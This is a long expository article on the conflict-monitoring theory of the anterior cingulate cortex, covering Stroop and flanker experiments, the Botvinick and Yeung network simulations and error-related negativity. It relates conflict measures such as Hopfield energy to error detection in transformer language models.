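# Conflict monitoring in the anterior cingulate cortex, and conflict signals as a warning of errors in neural networks

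## The Stroop task, the anterior cingulate cortex and how a language model picks an answer

In the Stroop task, a person looks at a colour word and names the colour of its ink. When the word RED appears in green ink, the right answer is "green", but reading is such a strong habit that "red" also comes to mind. Psychologists call this an incongruent trial because the ink and the word call for different responses. RED in red ink is a congruent trial. Most people still answer incongruent trials correctly, but they take longer and make somewhat more mistakes.

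In *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001) proposed that a region of the frontal lobe called the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) becomes more active when two incompatible responses are triggered at once, as on such a trial. According to this conflict-monitoring theory, the ACC's activity then leads the brain to focus more on the task. The same idea can be tried on artificial neural networks, such as the language models behind chatbots. Competition between two answers inside a network might be a warning that the answer it gives is wrong.

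### The Stroop and flanker tasks

In *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, Stroop (1935) had 100 students name the colours of solid squares and the ink colours of words that spelled a different colour. They averaged 63.3 seconds per sheet of 100 squares and 110.3 seconds per sheet of 100 words, or 74% longer. Mismatched ink had little effect on reading. It slowed 70 students who read the words aloud and ignored the ink by only 2.3 seconds per 100 words, which was not a reliable difference.

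Accuracy suffers much less than speed. *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* describes an online version with typed answers, in which people started typing the ink colour after 859 milliseconds on congruent trials and 1,152 on incongruent ones. Their error rate rose only from 4.5% to 5.9%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Accuracy fell more in the *Open access dataset integrating EEG and fNIRS during Stroop tasks*, from 93.5% on neutral items to 89.7% on incongruent ones.

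Many later experiments use the Eriksen flanker task. A person responds to a central letter or arrow, with the left hand for one target and the right hand for the other, and ignores the symbols on either side. These flanking symbols indicate the same response as the target on congruent trials and the opposite response on incongruent trials.

### The anterior cingulate cortex and how researchers record from it

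The ACC lies on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, where the brain's two hemispheres face each other. It curves like a collar around the front of the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the hemispheres. Most experiments on conflict study its dorsal part, above the corpus callosum and behind the front bend, which anatomists also call the anterior midcingulate cortex. Its function is hard to determine because it becomes active in so many tasks, including those involving language, memory and movement.

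Much of the evidence comes from functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in the oxygen content of blood. Researchers use these changes to infer how active nearby neurons are. *Inferring neural sources from electroencephalography* (Phillips, Vakilna and colleagues, 2026) explains that fMRI locates activity well, but that blood flow changes over seconds. A Stroop answer takes about one second, so fMRI cannot easily separate what happened before the answer from what happened after it.

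There is also some doubt about what the blood signal measures. According to *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations*, a review of fMRI, it follows the input that a region receives and processes more closely than the spikes its neurons send out. A rise in the ACC could therefore reflect input about a conflict that arose elsewhere. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) reports a more basic problem. In scans of 40 people, oxygen consumption moved in the opposite direction to the signal in about 40% of the voxels (the small cubes that make up a scan) whose signal changed during a task. Averaged over larger areas, though, increases in the signal did go with increases in consumption. Since the ACC findings are mostly increases, this problem is probably less serious for them than for reports of reduced activity.

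Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the summed electrical currents of many neurons. It tracks these currents from one millisecond to the next but locates their sources poorly. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* points out that different patterns of activity in the cortex can produce identical patterns on the scalp. Deep sources are the hardest to locate. In 1994, researchers estimated that the error-related negativity, a brief voltage change that follows a wrong response, most likely came from the ACC, but they could not rule out the neighbouring supplementary motor cortex.

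### How a system could tell that it needs more control

Cognitive control biases processing towards the current task and against habitual responses. In the Stroop task, it strengthens colour naming at the expense of reading. By 2001 there were several theories of what control does, but very little explanation of what triggers it. Botvinick and colleagues wrote that without such an explanation, control remains a homunculus, a little man in the head who "just knows" when to step in.

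The brain must track how a task is going, because people adjust their control to circumstances they could not know in advance. They show more Stroop interference on the first one or two trials of a block than later on. After a mistake, they slow down and become more accurate. They also show less interference when incongruent trials are common than when they are rare.

Many processes run in the brain at the same time, and they conflict where their pathways cross. Someone who tries to type from dictation while reading aloud will do both badly, and will sometimes type a word that should have been spoken. If control exists to prevent such conflict, then conflict is a sign of too little control. The proposed answer is therefore that a monitor measures the current level of conflict and passes the result to the systems that exert control, which then strengthen their influence.

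Response conflict can appear in muscle activity. Botvinick and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment that recorded muscle activity in both hands during the flanker task. When people reversed an error, the muscles for the wrong and right responses were typically active at the same time.

The proposal is attractive because conflict can be computed without the right answer, which removes the need for a homunculus. Botvinick and colleagues define conflict as the simultaneous activation of incompatible representations, and their formula for it uses only the activity of the competing units and the strength of the connections between them. Because the formula doesn't include the right answer, conflict can warn of errors only to the extent that the two occur together.

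### From prompt to answer in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in a stack of layers. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, give the example of a Llama model that needs four tokens for "Colosseum". Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to it:

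new vector = old vector + output of attention + output of the MLP

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector at a given layer is the token's hidden state, and researchers call the running total across layers the residual stream. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. Attention doesn't use information from later tokens, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt, and the model picks the next token there.

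After the final layer, the model turns the hidden state into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function then converts them into probabilities that sum to one, by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

probability of token i = exp(logit i) / sum of exp(logit j) over all tokens j

Suppose the prompt describes the word RED printed in green ink and asks for the ink colour. If "green" has a logit of 7, "red" has 5 and everything else is far below, the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. If the logit of "red" rises to 6, they become 0.73 and 0.27. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits, so logits of 107 and 106 would also give 0.73 and 0.27.

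The simplest rule is to output the most probable token, although many systems draw one at random according to the probabilities. The model then adds the new token to its input and runs again. Under the simplest rule, the answer in the example is "green" both times, so a reader can't tell from the text that "red" was closer to being chosen in the second case. Detecting this conflict requires examining the numbers behind the text.

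### Reading and changing a network's activity

A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from a network's hidden states, such as whether the answer it is about to give is wrong. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare probes to thermometers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives a clear example from networks that count objects in images. In the final layers, a probe could accurately read the count from the hidden states for the parts of the image that held the objects, but those states no longer influenced the output. In the middle layers, the hidden states for those parts did influence the output, but the count was hard to read from them.

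Single neurons are difficult to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much wider network meant to get around this. It learns to rebuild a hidden state from a small number of active units, called sparse features, which often correspond to something a person can recognise. Its training penalises both the error in the rebuilt state and the total activity of the features. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features describe a step of computation instead of a state at one place. Both methods call for some caution. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that many of the features that sparse autoencoders extract may be illusory or play no part in what the model does.

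Researchers have to interfere with a piece of activity to find out what it causes. In ablation, they remove the activity, for example by setting it to zero, and check whether the output changes. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), ablating features that mattered to both a probe and the model's answer flipped the answer far more often than ablating the same number of features that mattered only to the probe. A lack of effect is harder to interpret. Sawant and Krejčí describe attention components that continue repeated patterns in a text, where weaker components take over with almost no loss of accuracy when researchers remove the strongest one.

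Patching replaces some of a model's activity on one input with its activity on another. Lincroft and colleagues use a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, which the model completes with "Paris", and one about the Colosseum, which it completes with "Rome". They copy a hidden state from the first run into the second. If the model then completes the Colosseum prompt with "Paris", the copied state was enough to change the city in its answer.

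A common score for error detectors, whether they use a probe or a simple measure of conflict, is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly drawn error above a randomly drawn correct answer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With equal numbers of congruent and incongruent trials in the online Stroop experiment, an alarm that went off on every incongruent trial would have an AUROC of about 0.54, and 94% of its alarms would be false. A graded measure of conflict could do better, since the word presumably interferes more on some trials than on others. AUROC does not depend on how rare errors are, so a detector with a high score can still raise mostly false alarms if the system seldom fails.

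### Conflict, error, difficulty and effort

Incongruent Stroop trials make two responses compete, but they are also harder, take longer and produce more errors. A signal that tracks any one of these factors will therefore correlate with the others. The Stroop task alone cannot show which factor the signal tracks, but the factors do vary separately in other tasks.

A free choice creates conflict even when no option is wrong. In one experiment that Botvinick and colleagues review, people felt a tap on one of two fingers and lifted whichever finger they liked. The task was easy and quick, but the two movements were incompatible and nothing determined which one to make. The ACC was more active than when people simply lifted the tapped finger. A language model is in a similar position when a user asks it to name any colour and "red" and "blue" are about equally probable.

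An error can also occur without conflict. A beginner in French who has wrongly learned that the word for green is "rouge" will say "rouge" at once when shown a green square. Almost anyone who knows some French gets this item right, but the beginner has no rival answer active, so an alarm based on conflict would miss the error. Language models are also known to make errors like this, since they can state a falsehood with high probability.

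Difficulty is best understood as a property of the item, namely how often people or models of a certain kind get it wrong. Most people outside West Africa couldn't name the capital of Burkina Faso, but someone who grew up in Ouagadougou answers correctly without hesitating or considering another answer.

Effort is the amount of processing an item takes. Researchers measure it by response time in people and by the number of generated tokens in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A task can take a lot of effort and still produce few errors. For example, counting aloud from one to two hundred takes a while, but few people make mistakes because each number follows from the last.

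This leaves two questions about trained networks. Can researchers measure conflict between possible answers inside a network, in a sense close enough to the brain theory to call it conflict? If so, does a high value indicate errors, or only items that are difficult and take a lot of processing?

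## Simulations that define conflict and measure it

To measure conflict in a network, Botvinick and colleagues chose a rule that turns the activity of its units into a number. They tried it on small simulated networks that psychologists had already built to model the Stroop task and similar experiments. Each unit in these networks has a level of activity and excites or inhibits other units through weighted connections. Each unit stands for one thing, such as the response "red", which is rarely true of a neuron in a language model. Incompatible responses are therefore easy to identify, because their units inhibit each other.

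### Berlyne's requirements and Hopfield energy

In the late 1950s, the psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed that a measure of conflict should increase with the absolute activation of the competing responses and with their number, and should be greatest when they are equally active. For example, two very attractive job offers cause more conflict than two dull ones, a third good offer adds to the conflict, and there is little conflict if one offer is far better than the rest.

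Berlyne's own measure was the entropy of the competing responses multiplied by their average activation. Entropy rises when there are more alternatives and when their probabilities are more even, and the average activation accounts for the responses' absolute strength. Botvinick and colleagues decided against this measure because entropy requires probabilities, while the units in their networks only have activities. Activities can be converted into probabilities in different ways, and the result depends on the method. For two responses with activities of 0.9 and 0.1, dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and Berlyne's measure is 0.23 (with entropy in bits). The softmax function gives probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31, and the measure is 0.45.

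They used Hopfield energy, a quantity that the physicist John Hopfield defined in 1982 and that needs only the activities and the weights:

E = −Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ wᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the activities of two units, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between them. The sums run over all the response units. Inhibitory weights are negative, so the minus sign makes the energy positive when two units that inhibit each other are both active. If only one of them is active, the product of their activities is zero and there is no conflict. Two active units that excite each other would lower the energy, but the response layers in these simulations contain only inhibitory connections.

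If two responses inhibit each other with a weight of −1, activities of 0.6 and 0.6 give a product of 0.36, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09, so conflict is four times as high when the responses are tied. Adding a third response at 0.6 to the tied pair makes three competing pairs, with a total of 1.08. The double sum actually counts every pair twice, which makes the energies of the first two examples 0.72 and 0.18. *Item-Specific Adaptation and the Conflict-Monitoring Hypothesis* (Blais, Robidoux and colleagues, 2007) counts each pair only once, since the second count adds no information when the inhibition is equally strong in both directions.

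Energy meets Berlyne's requirement about equality only if total activity stays the same. Activities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, which is more than any other two activities that add up to one. But 0.3 and 0.3 give only 0.09, the same as 0.1 and 0.9. A low energy can therefore mean either that one response has clearly won or that two weak responses are tied. In *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, Nozari (2020) discusses how speakers catch their own slips and treats similar levels of activation as the sign that an error is likely. On that view, an error would be likely in a weak tie even though energy is low.

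### The Stroop network

Cohen and Huston published the Stroop network in 1994. It has a layer of units for ink colours, a layer for words, and a response layer with one unit for "red" and one for "green". A fourth layer has two task units, one for colour naming and one for word reading. Botvinick and colleagues added a single conflict unit, whose activity at every step equals the energy of the response layer.

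*Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control (Botvinick et al., 2001)* gives the weights and rebuilds the network in PsyNeuLink, a software package for cognitive models. Word units excite the responses more strongly (with a weight of 2.5) than colour units do (1.5), because people have far more practice at reading words than at naming colours. Units in the same layer inhibit each other with a weight of −2. Each task unit and the units in its pathway excite each other with a weight of 4, so the colour-naming unit supports all the colour units. Without that support, the network would answer "red" to the word RED in green ink.

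A trial begins with only the task, as when a person prepares before the word appears. The colour-naming unit becomes active while extra inhibition suppresses the responses. This inhibition ends when the word and ink colour are presented. If the word is RED and the ink is green, the word pathway excites "red" and the colour pathway excites "green". The two responses inhibit each other, and the model normally responds "green".

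Average conflict over 100 trials of each kind was higher on incongruent trials than on congruent or neutral ones, but it was well above zero on congruent trials too. Both responses have resting activity above zero and move towards it as soon as the extra inhibition ends, so conflict rose quickly on every trial before the three curves separated. A single energy value is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline from comparable trials.

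An incongruent trial causes more conflict when control is weaker. Suppose the unit for green ink has an activity of 0.9 and the unit for the word RED has 0.3. "Green" then receives 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 from its pathway, and "red" receives 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75. A weaker colour-naming unit gives the colour units less support and inhibits the word-reading unit less, so the word pathway is more active. If the activities change to 0.7 and 0.4, "green" receives 1.05 and "red" receives 1.00. The responses are now almost evenly matched, so it takes longer for one to suppress the other. When Botvinick and colleagues weakened the input from the colour-naming unit in their network, conflict on incongruent trials reached a higher peak.

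### Conflict when every answer is acceptable

In word-stem completion, a person sees the first letters of a word and gives any word that begins with them. Botvinick and colleagues simulated this task with McClelland and Rumelhart's 1981 model of reading. In the model, units for line segments activate letter units, which activate units for four-letter words. The word units inhibit each other. In this simulation, the conflict unit measured the energy of the word layer.

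The researchers chose 20 words at random and presented each one either in full or as only its first two letters. A full word such as FISH soon dominated the word layer, and conflict rose only briefly. The stem FI activated FISH, FIND, FINE, FIRE and others at once, and conflict was much higher and lasted longer. Some runs ended in a permanent tie between two words, which alone might have explained the difference, so the researchers repeated the simulation with added inhibition between letters. This removed the ties, but conflict was still higher for stems than for full words.

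Any of these completions would be acceptable, so an alarm based on energy would go off in a task where a wrong answer is hardly possible. The size of the signal depends on how the options compare. A stem with one strongly preferred completion causes little conflict because that completion quickly suppresses the others.

Botvinick and colleagues also mention a neural network, described by Dean Pomerleau in 1992, that steered a vehicle using camera images. On an ordinary stretch of road, its output units formed a single bell-shaped peak of activity. At a fork, both roads activated the output units, and the pattern no longer fitted such a peak. Pomerleau measured this mismatch and used it as a signal that the network needed outside guidance. The mismatch showed that there was a choice to make, but not which road led to the destination.

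### Conflict on errors

Botvinick and colleagues used a flanker network by Servan-Schreiber to compare wrong answers with right ones. It has units for the letters H and S in the left, central and right positions, and three attention units that can favour one position over the others. The network responds when one of its two response units crosses a threshold. Random noise changes the activity of every unit at each step, so response times vary and the network sometimes makes a mistake.

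Over 500 trials, conflict was higher and lasted longer on errors than on correct trials. The difference appeared in both congruent and incongruent trials. An error occurs when noise gives the wrong response a head start and it crosses the threshold first. The letters continue to activate the right response, so both responses are active for a while just after the error. On correct trials, conflict peaks before the response. This difference in timing could help a system detect its own errors, but most of the conflict on an error comes too late to prevent it.

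Noise can also give the wrong response a head start without causing an error. If the right response overtakes it in time, the answer is correct but slow.

In a later model, conflict rose without a matching rise in errors. Jones, Cho and colleagues (2002), in *A computational model of anterior cingulate function in speeded response tasks*, studied tasks in which some stimuli were rare. In one, people pressed a button when they saw a target and did nothing otherwise. Targets appeared on only 17% of trials, yet people almost never missed one. The network was also nearly perfect, although conflict was higher for rare stimuli than for frequent ones. The wrong decision about a target in this task is to do nothing, so if that decision is briefly ahead, the right one can still overtake it and trigger the button press. When the task had two buttons, a brief lead for the wrong decision could trigger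 an irreversible response, and both the people and the network made more errors on rare stimuli. Whether conflict leads to an error thus depends partly on how soon the system has to commit to a response.

### From conflict to control

In the simulations of the Stroop and flanker tasks described so far, Botvinick and colleagues set the strength of control by hand. In the second half of their paper, they connect the conflict unit to the units that exert control, so that conflict on one trial affects the next. The following equation determines the new level of control:

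C(t+1) = λC(t) + (1 − λ)(αE(t) + β)

C(t) is the level of control on trial t, and E(t) is the conflict on that trial. The constants α and β convert conflict to the scale of the control signal. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the old level. With a λ of 0.5, the new level is halfway between the old one and the level computed from the latest conflict. With a λ of 0.95, the latest trial contributes only 5%, so control changes slowly.

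In the flanker network, control is the input to the central attention unit. If control is 2 and λ is 0.5, an incongruent trial that brings αE + β to 3 raises control to 2.5, while a congruent trial that brings it to 1 lowers control to 1.5. The total input to the three attention units is always 3, so each side position receives 0.25 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. Attention is therefore more concentrated on the centre after high conflict than after low conflict.

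Botvinick and colleagues used the equation to reproduce three effects from experiments with people:

| Effect | What conflict adjusts | λ | How they measured conflict on a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less flanker interference after an incongruent trial | Attention to the central letter | 0.5 | Energy summed over the trial |
| Less Stroop interference when incongruent trials are common | Input to the colour-naming unit | 0.95 | Energy at the moment of response |
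| Slower and more accurate responses after an error | General readiness to respond | 0.75 | Energy summed over the trial |

Reduced interference after an incongruent trial is known as conflict adaptation. Gratton, Coles and Donchin reported in 1992 that after an incongruent flanker trial, people respond faster to another incongruent trial but more slowly to a congruent one. Narrower attention explains both effects, because it weakens helpful flankers as well as interfering ones. Greater effort alone should make people faster on both kinds of trial. The network showed the same pattern as people in both response times and error rates.

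The Stroop data came from an experiment by Tzelgov, Henik and Berger, in which the share of incongruent trials ranged from 12.5% to 37.5%. As incongruent trials became more common, interference, measured as the delay on incongruent trials compared with neutral ones, shrank, but the advantage of congruent trials over neutral ones did not reliably change. In the network, frequent incongruent trials kept the colour-naming unit strongly active, which reduced interference much more than it changed the advantage of congruent trials.

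Botvinick and colleagues simulated behaviour after errors with a simple network that had two stimuli and two responses. A priming unit raises the activity of both responses before the stimulus arrives. Strong priming makes the network fast but inaccurate, because noise can then push the wrong response over the threshold. The researchers made α negative so that conflict would reduce priming. Since errors cause a lot of conflict, the network became slower and more accurate after an error, then returned to normal over the next few trials. It slowed most after the errors with the most conflict.

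The equation does not take into account whether an answer was wrong, so the network should also slow down after a correct answer with high conflict. Botvinick and colleagues proposed using stimuli of varying clarity to test this in people. With the same settings, the network also reproduced the tendency of response times on correct trials to be more alike when the trials are close together.

### What the simulations can establish

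A successful simulation shows that a mechanism can produce a result, but the brain might produce the same result with a different mechanism.

The case for sufficiency is strongest in the first set of simulations. Botvinick and colleagues took the networks from earlier publications with their weights unchanged and applied the same energy formula to all of them, so they had no free parameters. They acknowledge that their choice of networks was not neutral, because all three share the theory's assumptions about parallel, interacting processes. The simulations of the control loop involved more choices, since each had its own values of λ, α and β, and the Stroop simulation used a different measure of conflict. The researchers also changed the noise in the flanker network and one set of weights in the Stroop network to improve the fit, although they report that the overall patterns did not depend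 on these changes.

Blais and colleagues showed that the Stroop version of the loop cannot reproduce a result from an experiment by Jacoby, Lindsay and Hessels. In that experiment, half of all trials were congruent, but some colour words usually appeared in matching ink and others usually in mismatching ink. People showed more interference for the words that usually matched. The model lacks this difference between words because its single colour-naming unit strengthens all colours equally. In simulations, interference was 164.2 cycles (the network's time steps) for mostly congruent items and 163.5 for mostly incongruent items. When Blais and colleagues let conflict adjust control of each colour separately, the values became 191.5 and 161.3.

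Conflict adaptation is a problem for both versions. In people, it seems to weaken but not disappear when researchers leave out trials that repeat the previous stimulus. The version that controls the whole colour pathway predicts no change, while the version that controls each colour separately predicts that adaptation will disappear. Blais and colleagues obtained the intermediate result in preliminary simulations that combined the two. Their objection therefore concerns where control acts, not the idea of a conflict monitor.

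The temporal-learning account is a more serious challenge because it explains, without conflict, why interference is greater when most trials are congruent. According to this account, people learn when to expect their own response and briefly lower their threshold for responding around that time. If most trials are congruent, they expect to respond early, so the threshold drops too soon to help on the slower incongruent trials. Schmidt showed in 2013 that a model of this kind also produces the greater interference.

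Sprengel, Tomat and colleagues (2022), in *Dissociating selectivity adjustments from temporal learning*, argue that established experiments cannot rule out temporal learning as the only cause of the effect. They propose having people switch between two tasks in which the relevant and irrelevant features trade places. If settings partly carry over from one task to the other, temporal learning and adjustments of attention make opposite predictions about when the effect should be larger. Two experiments that fit this design favoured adjustments of attention, but people might also have used the match between features as a clue to which task they were doing.

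Jones and colleagues looked for the loop in individual trials. They gave their network the same sequences of stimuli that 65 people had seen, once with the loop intact and once with control fixed at its average level. They tested whether the intact version explained additional variation in the people's response times and errors, and concluded that conflict helps to adjust performance. This is a harder test than matching averages, but it still relies on behaviour, so it cannot show where in the brain the adjustment originates.

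In all their simulations, Botvinick and colleagues measured conflict only among the final responses, or among whole words in stem completion. They chose this level because all the tasks require selecting a response, and because conflict at earlier stages usually affects the responses as well. But some interference does not involve competing responses. In a flanker task where T and W call for the same lever movement, people respond more slowly to TWT than to TTT. Tasks can also compete, for example when a colour word draws attention to reading even though it matches the ink. Botvinick and colleagues left open whether the ACC responds to these kinds of conflict.

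They also left open how the brain would calculate conflict. Models still use Hopfield energy. *Error‐Related Brain Activity Indicates Immediate Auto‐Cancellation of Action Slips* (2025) applies it to two response units, one for each hand, and uses the result to direct attention. The brain could use something simpler. If competing responses all excite a shared pool of inhibitory neurons, the pool will be most active when several responses are active together. The ACC would then only need to receive a signal from that pool, and most of the calculation would happen in the region where the responses compete.

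## Simulations that detect errors from conflict after the response

In the flanker simulation by Botvinick and colleagues, most of the conflict on error trials came just after the wrong response. The human brain produces an electrical signal with similar timing, and researchers later used the same network to test whether conflict could explain this signal.

### The error-related negativity

People who press the wrong button in a fast task usually realise it at once. In the early 1990s, Falkenstein, Gehring and their colleagues recorded EEG during such tasks and found a brief negative voltage over the middle of the scalp, towards the front. This error-related negativity (ERN) begins around the time of the wrong response, often slightly before it, and peaks about 100 milliseconds afterwards. It appears whether people see or hear the stimulus, and whether they respond with a hand or a foot.

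Nobody has told the person about the error by then, so the signal must come from information already in the brain. This is puzzling because the brain seems to need the right answer to recognise the error, but if it had that answer, it should have given it. Many researchers assumed that the brain compares its response with the correct one, which leaves unexplained how it finds the correct response so soon after giving a wrong one.

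The psychologist Patrick Rabbitt and his colleagues had already suggested an answer. People sometimes respond before they have finished processing the stimulus, and the processing continues afterwards. Rabbitt compared this to a committee that reaches a decision early and finds out it was wrong as more votes come in. People correct some errors within 20 milliseconds, which is too fast for them to have noticed the error and then prepared a new response. When Rabbitt and Vyas showed the stimulus for longer, people corrected more of their errors.

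### Conflict after a hasty response

In *The Neural Basis of Error Detection*, Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen (2004) combined this idea with conflict monitoring. If the right response becomes active while the wrong one is still active, the two conflict. The ACC could register this conflict without information about which response is right.

The simulations used the flanker network with mostly the same settings as before. One cycle of the network stands for 16 milliseconds. When the letter S appears between two Hs, noise can push the response "H" over the threshold first. Attention favours the central letter, so "S" then becomes more active while "H" is still active. Conflict is the energy of the response layer, which in this network is six times the product of the two activities. If "H" is at 0.3 and "S" is at 0.2, conflict is 0.36. Only positive activity counts, so conflict disappears once "S"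 has pushed the activity of "H" below zero.

On correct trials, little conflict remains after the response, because further processing strengthens the correct response and suppresses the other one. The difference in conflict between errors and correct trials emerged around the time of the response and peaked five cycles (80 milliseconds) later, much like the ERN.

This timing answers an objection to the theory. Incongruent trials cause conflict even when people answer correctly, yet no negative voltage like the ERN follows those answers. The simulation predicts that the voltage on these trials comes before the response. Yeung and colleagues identified it with the N2, a negative voltage that appears roughly 250 to 350 milliseconds after the stimulus and is larger on incongruent trials. They tested this in 16 students doing a flanker task with arrows. The N2 effect was largest 88 milliseconds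 before the response, and the ERN peaked 56 milliseconds after it. This gap of 144 milliseconds equals the nine cycles between the two peaks in the network. The estimated sources of the two voltages were 1.1 centimetres apart, within the usual variation of such estimates. However, the network did not reproduce how much larger the ERN was than the N2.

The N2 is weak evidence about whether conflict or processing time drives the signal. It was larger on slow trials (8.0 microvolts) than on fast ones (4.8). The difference was smaller between congruent and incongruent trials with similar response times (5.1 and 6.9 microvolts). The network showed the same pattern because conflict delays its responses, but a signal that grows only with processing time would also be larger on slow trials.

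Conflict after the response can be larger for easy items than for difficult ones. Scheffers and Coles reported in 2000 that the ERN is larger after errors on congruent trials than after errors on incongruent ones. The theory can explain this, although it seems to predict the opposite because congruent trials are easier and involve less competition. Every letter on a congruent trial supports the right response, so after an error that response quickly becomes active and conflicts strongly with the wrong one. The network reproduced the result because the size of its signal depended on how strongly the evidence went on to favour the other response.

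### A detector with a threshold

Yeung and colleagues then used conflict to detect errors. Their detector adds up the conflict after each response and signals an error if the total exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more errors but also causes more false alarms.

The first test of the detector used a version of the network that imitates people who try hard to be accurate. This version has a higher threshold for responding and directs more attention to the central letter. In 1,000 trials, it made 90 errors and gave 910 correct responses. One setting of the detector caught 75% of the errors (about 68) and raised false alarms on 4.5% of the correct trials (about 41), so only about 62% of its alarms were right.

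As errors become rarer, a larger share of the alarms are false. If a system made one error in every 100 trials and the detector kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, 10,000 trials would produce 75 correct alarms and about 446 false ones, so only 14% of the alarms would be correct.

Most of the false alarms occur because conflict on correct trials takes a few cycles to fade after the response. The detector improves if it starts adding up conflict only after those cycles. The table compares this version with the original and with people in Rabbitt's experiments, who pressed a key when they noticed an error.

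| Detector | Error rate | Errors caught | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network told to be accurate, no wait | 9–10% | 75% | 62% |
| Network told to be accurate, with a wait | 9–10% | 95% | Over 97% |
| Network with neutral settings, wait of six cycles | 15% | 92% | Over 80% |
| People in Rabbitt's experiments | About 5% | 80–95% | 91–93% |

Waiting six cycles, or about 96 milliseconds, cut false alarms in the accurate network from 4.5% of correct trials to about 0.3%. At that rate, about three quarters of the alarms would still be right in a system that made an error only once in 100 trials. These results depend on a well-chosen threshold, and finding it requires some trials on which the errors are already known.

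The detector resembles people in other ways too. In an experiment Rabbitt published in 2002, young adults took about 700 milliseconds to signal an error but only about 250 to correct one. The network also corrects some errors within one to three cycles, before the detector could add up enough conflict to signal an error. Detection takes longer because conflict has to be summed over some period, while a correction happens as soon as the right response crosses the threshold. People detected 79% of their errors when the next stimulus arrived a second after the error, but only 56% when it arrived after 150 milliseconds. The new stimulus may well disturb the processing that reveals the error.

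Yeung and colleagues acknowledge that these similarities do not prove that people detect errors in this way. A large ERN is also not enough for someone to consciously notice an error. In a 2001 experiment by Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, people had to look away from a stimulus but sometimes glanced at it first. They quickly corrected these eye movements, often without noticing them, and the ERN was just as large for the unnoticed errors as for the noticed ones. This fits the conflict theory, because every unnoticed error was followed by a correction.

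### Errors that cause little conflict

The detector works only if evidence keeps improving after the response and errors come from haste or noise, so that the system would have answered correctly with a little more time. The flanker task suits it well. In the arrow experiment, response times averaged 313 milliseconds for errors and 386 for correct responses, as one would expect if many errors were hasty.

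Detection becomes less reliable when either condition is weaker. Yeung and colleagues also simulated people who try to be fast, by lowering the model's threshold for responding and reducing its attention to the central letter. This version made three times as many errors as the accurate one. The correct response was less active after an error, so there was less conflict and the detector performed worst.

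A detector based on conflict after the response can miss many errors in the condition where they are most frequent. In Holroyd and Coles's 2002 version of the flanker task, the central letter was the same on 80% of trials. When the rare letter appeared between copies of the common one, people answered wrongly almost 70% of the time, yet the ERN was smaller on these errors than in the other conditions where it could be measured. It was largest when the common letter appeared between rare ones, where people made errors on less than 5% of trials. The network reproduced this pattern once it was given a bias towards the common letter and the common response. After an error on a rare letter, this bias kept the right response weak, so there was little conflict.

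The strength of the wrong response also affects conflict, for a similar reason. With the neutral settings, the network corrected 63% of its errors. A very active wrong response often suppressed the right one permanently, so the strongest errors caused the least conflict. With settings that made the network correct every error, stronger errors caused more conflict instead. Experiments with people have found both patterns. The ERN was larger after weak errors in a study where people corrected about 70% of their errors, and larger after forceful errors in a study where they corrected all of them.

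More time after the response does not help a system detect its error if it lacks the knowledge. The beginner who believes that "rouge" is the French word for green can look at the green square for another minute without thinking of "vert". Likewise, further computation does not help a language model detect a falsehood that it learned in training and has just output.

### Errors as outcomes that are worse than expected

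Holroyd and Coles explained the ERN differently, using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and penalties. In *A Mechanism for Error Detection in Speeded Response Time Tasks* (2005), Holroyd, Yeung and colleagues developed this explanation into a model that performs the flanker task and detects its own errors.

The model has one part that performs the task and another that monitors performance. The monitor receives information about the stimulus and the response. It has learned from earlier feedback which combinations lead to good outcomes and which to bad ones, such as pressing the left button for a letter that calls for the right one. It gives the current situation a value, a prediction of how well things will turn out. A sudden drop in this value means events are worse than expected. According to the theory, the monitor is in the basal ganglia, a group of structures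 deep in the brain, and neurons that release dopamine carry its signal to the ACC. The signal's arrival there produces the ERN, and the ACC uses the signal to improve performance.

If a correct response is worth 1 and an error is worth −1, someone who is right 95% of the time expects a value of 0.9, so an error causes a drop of 1.9. If errors occur on 70% of trials, the expected value is −0.4 and an error causes a drop of only 0.6. Holroyd and Coles explained the small ERN for rare letters between common ones this way. They proposed that people already expected to get these trials wrong. The conflict model explains the same result without any expectations, so the result cannot be used to choose between the two theories.

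Slower responses after an error do not distinguish between the two accounts either. Holroyd and colleagues predicted that people would slow down more after a larger error signal, and found that they did. But the network simulated by Botvinick and colleagues also slowed most after the errors with the most conflict.

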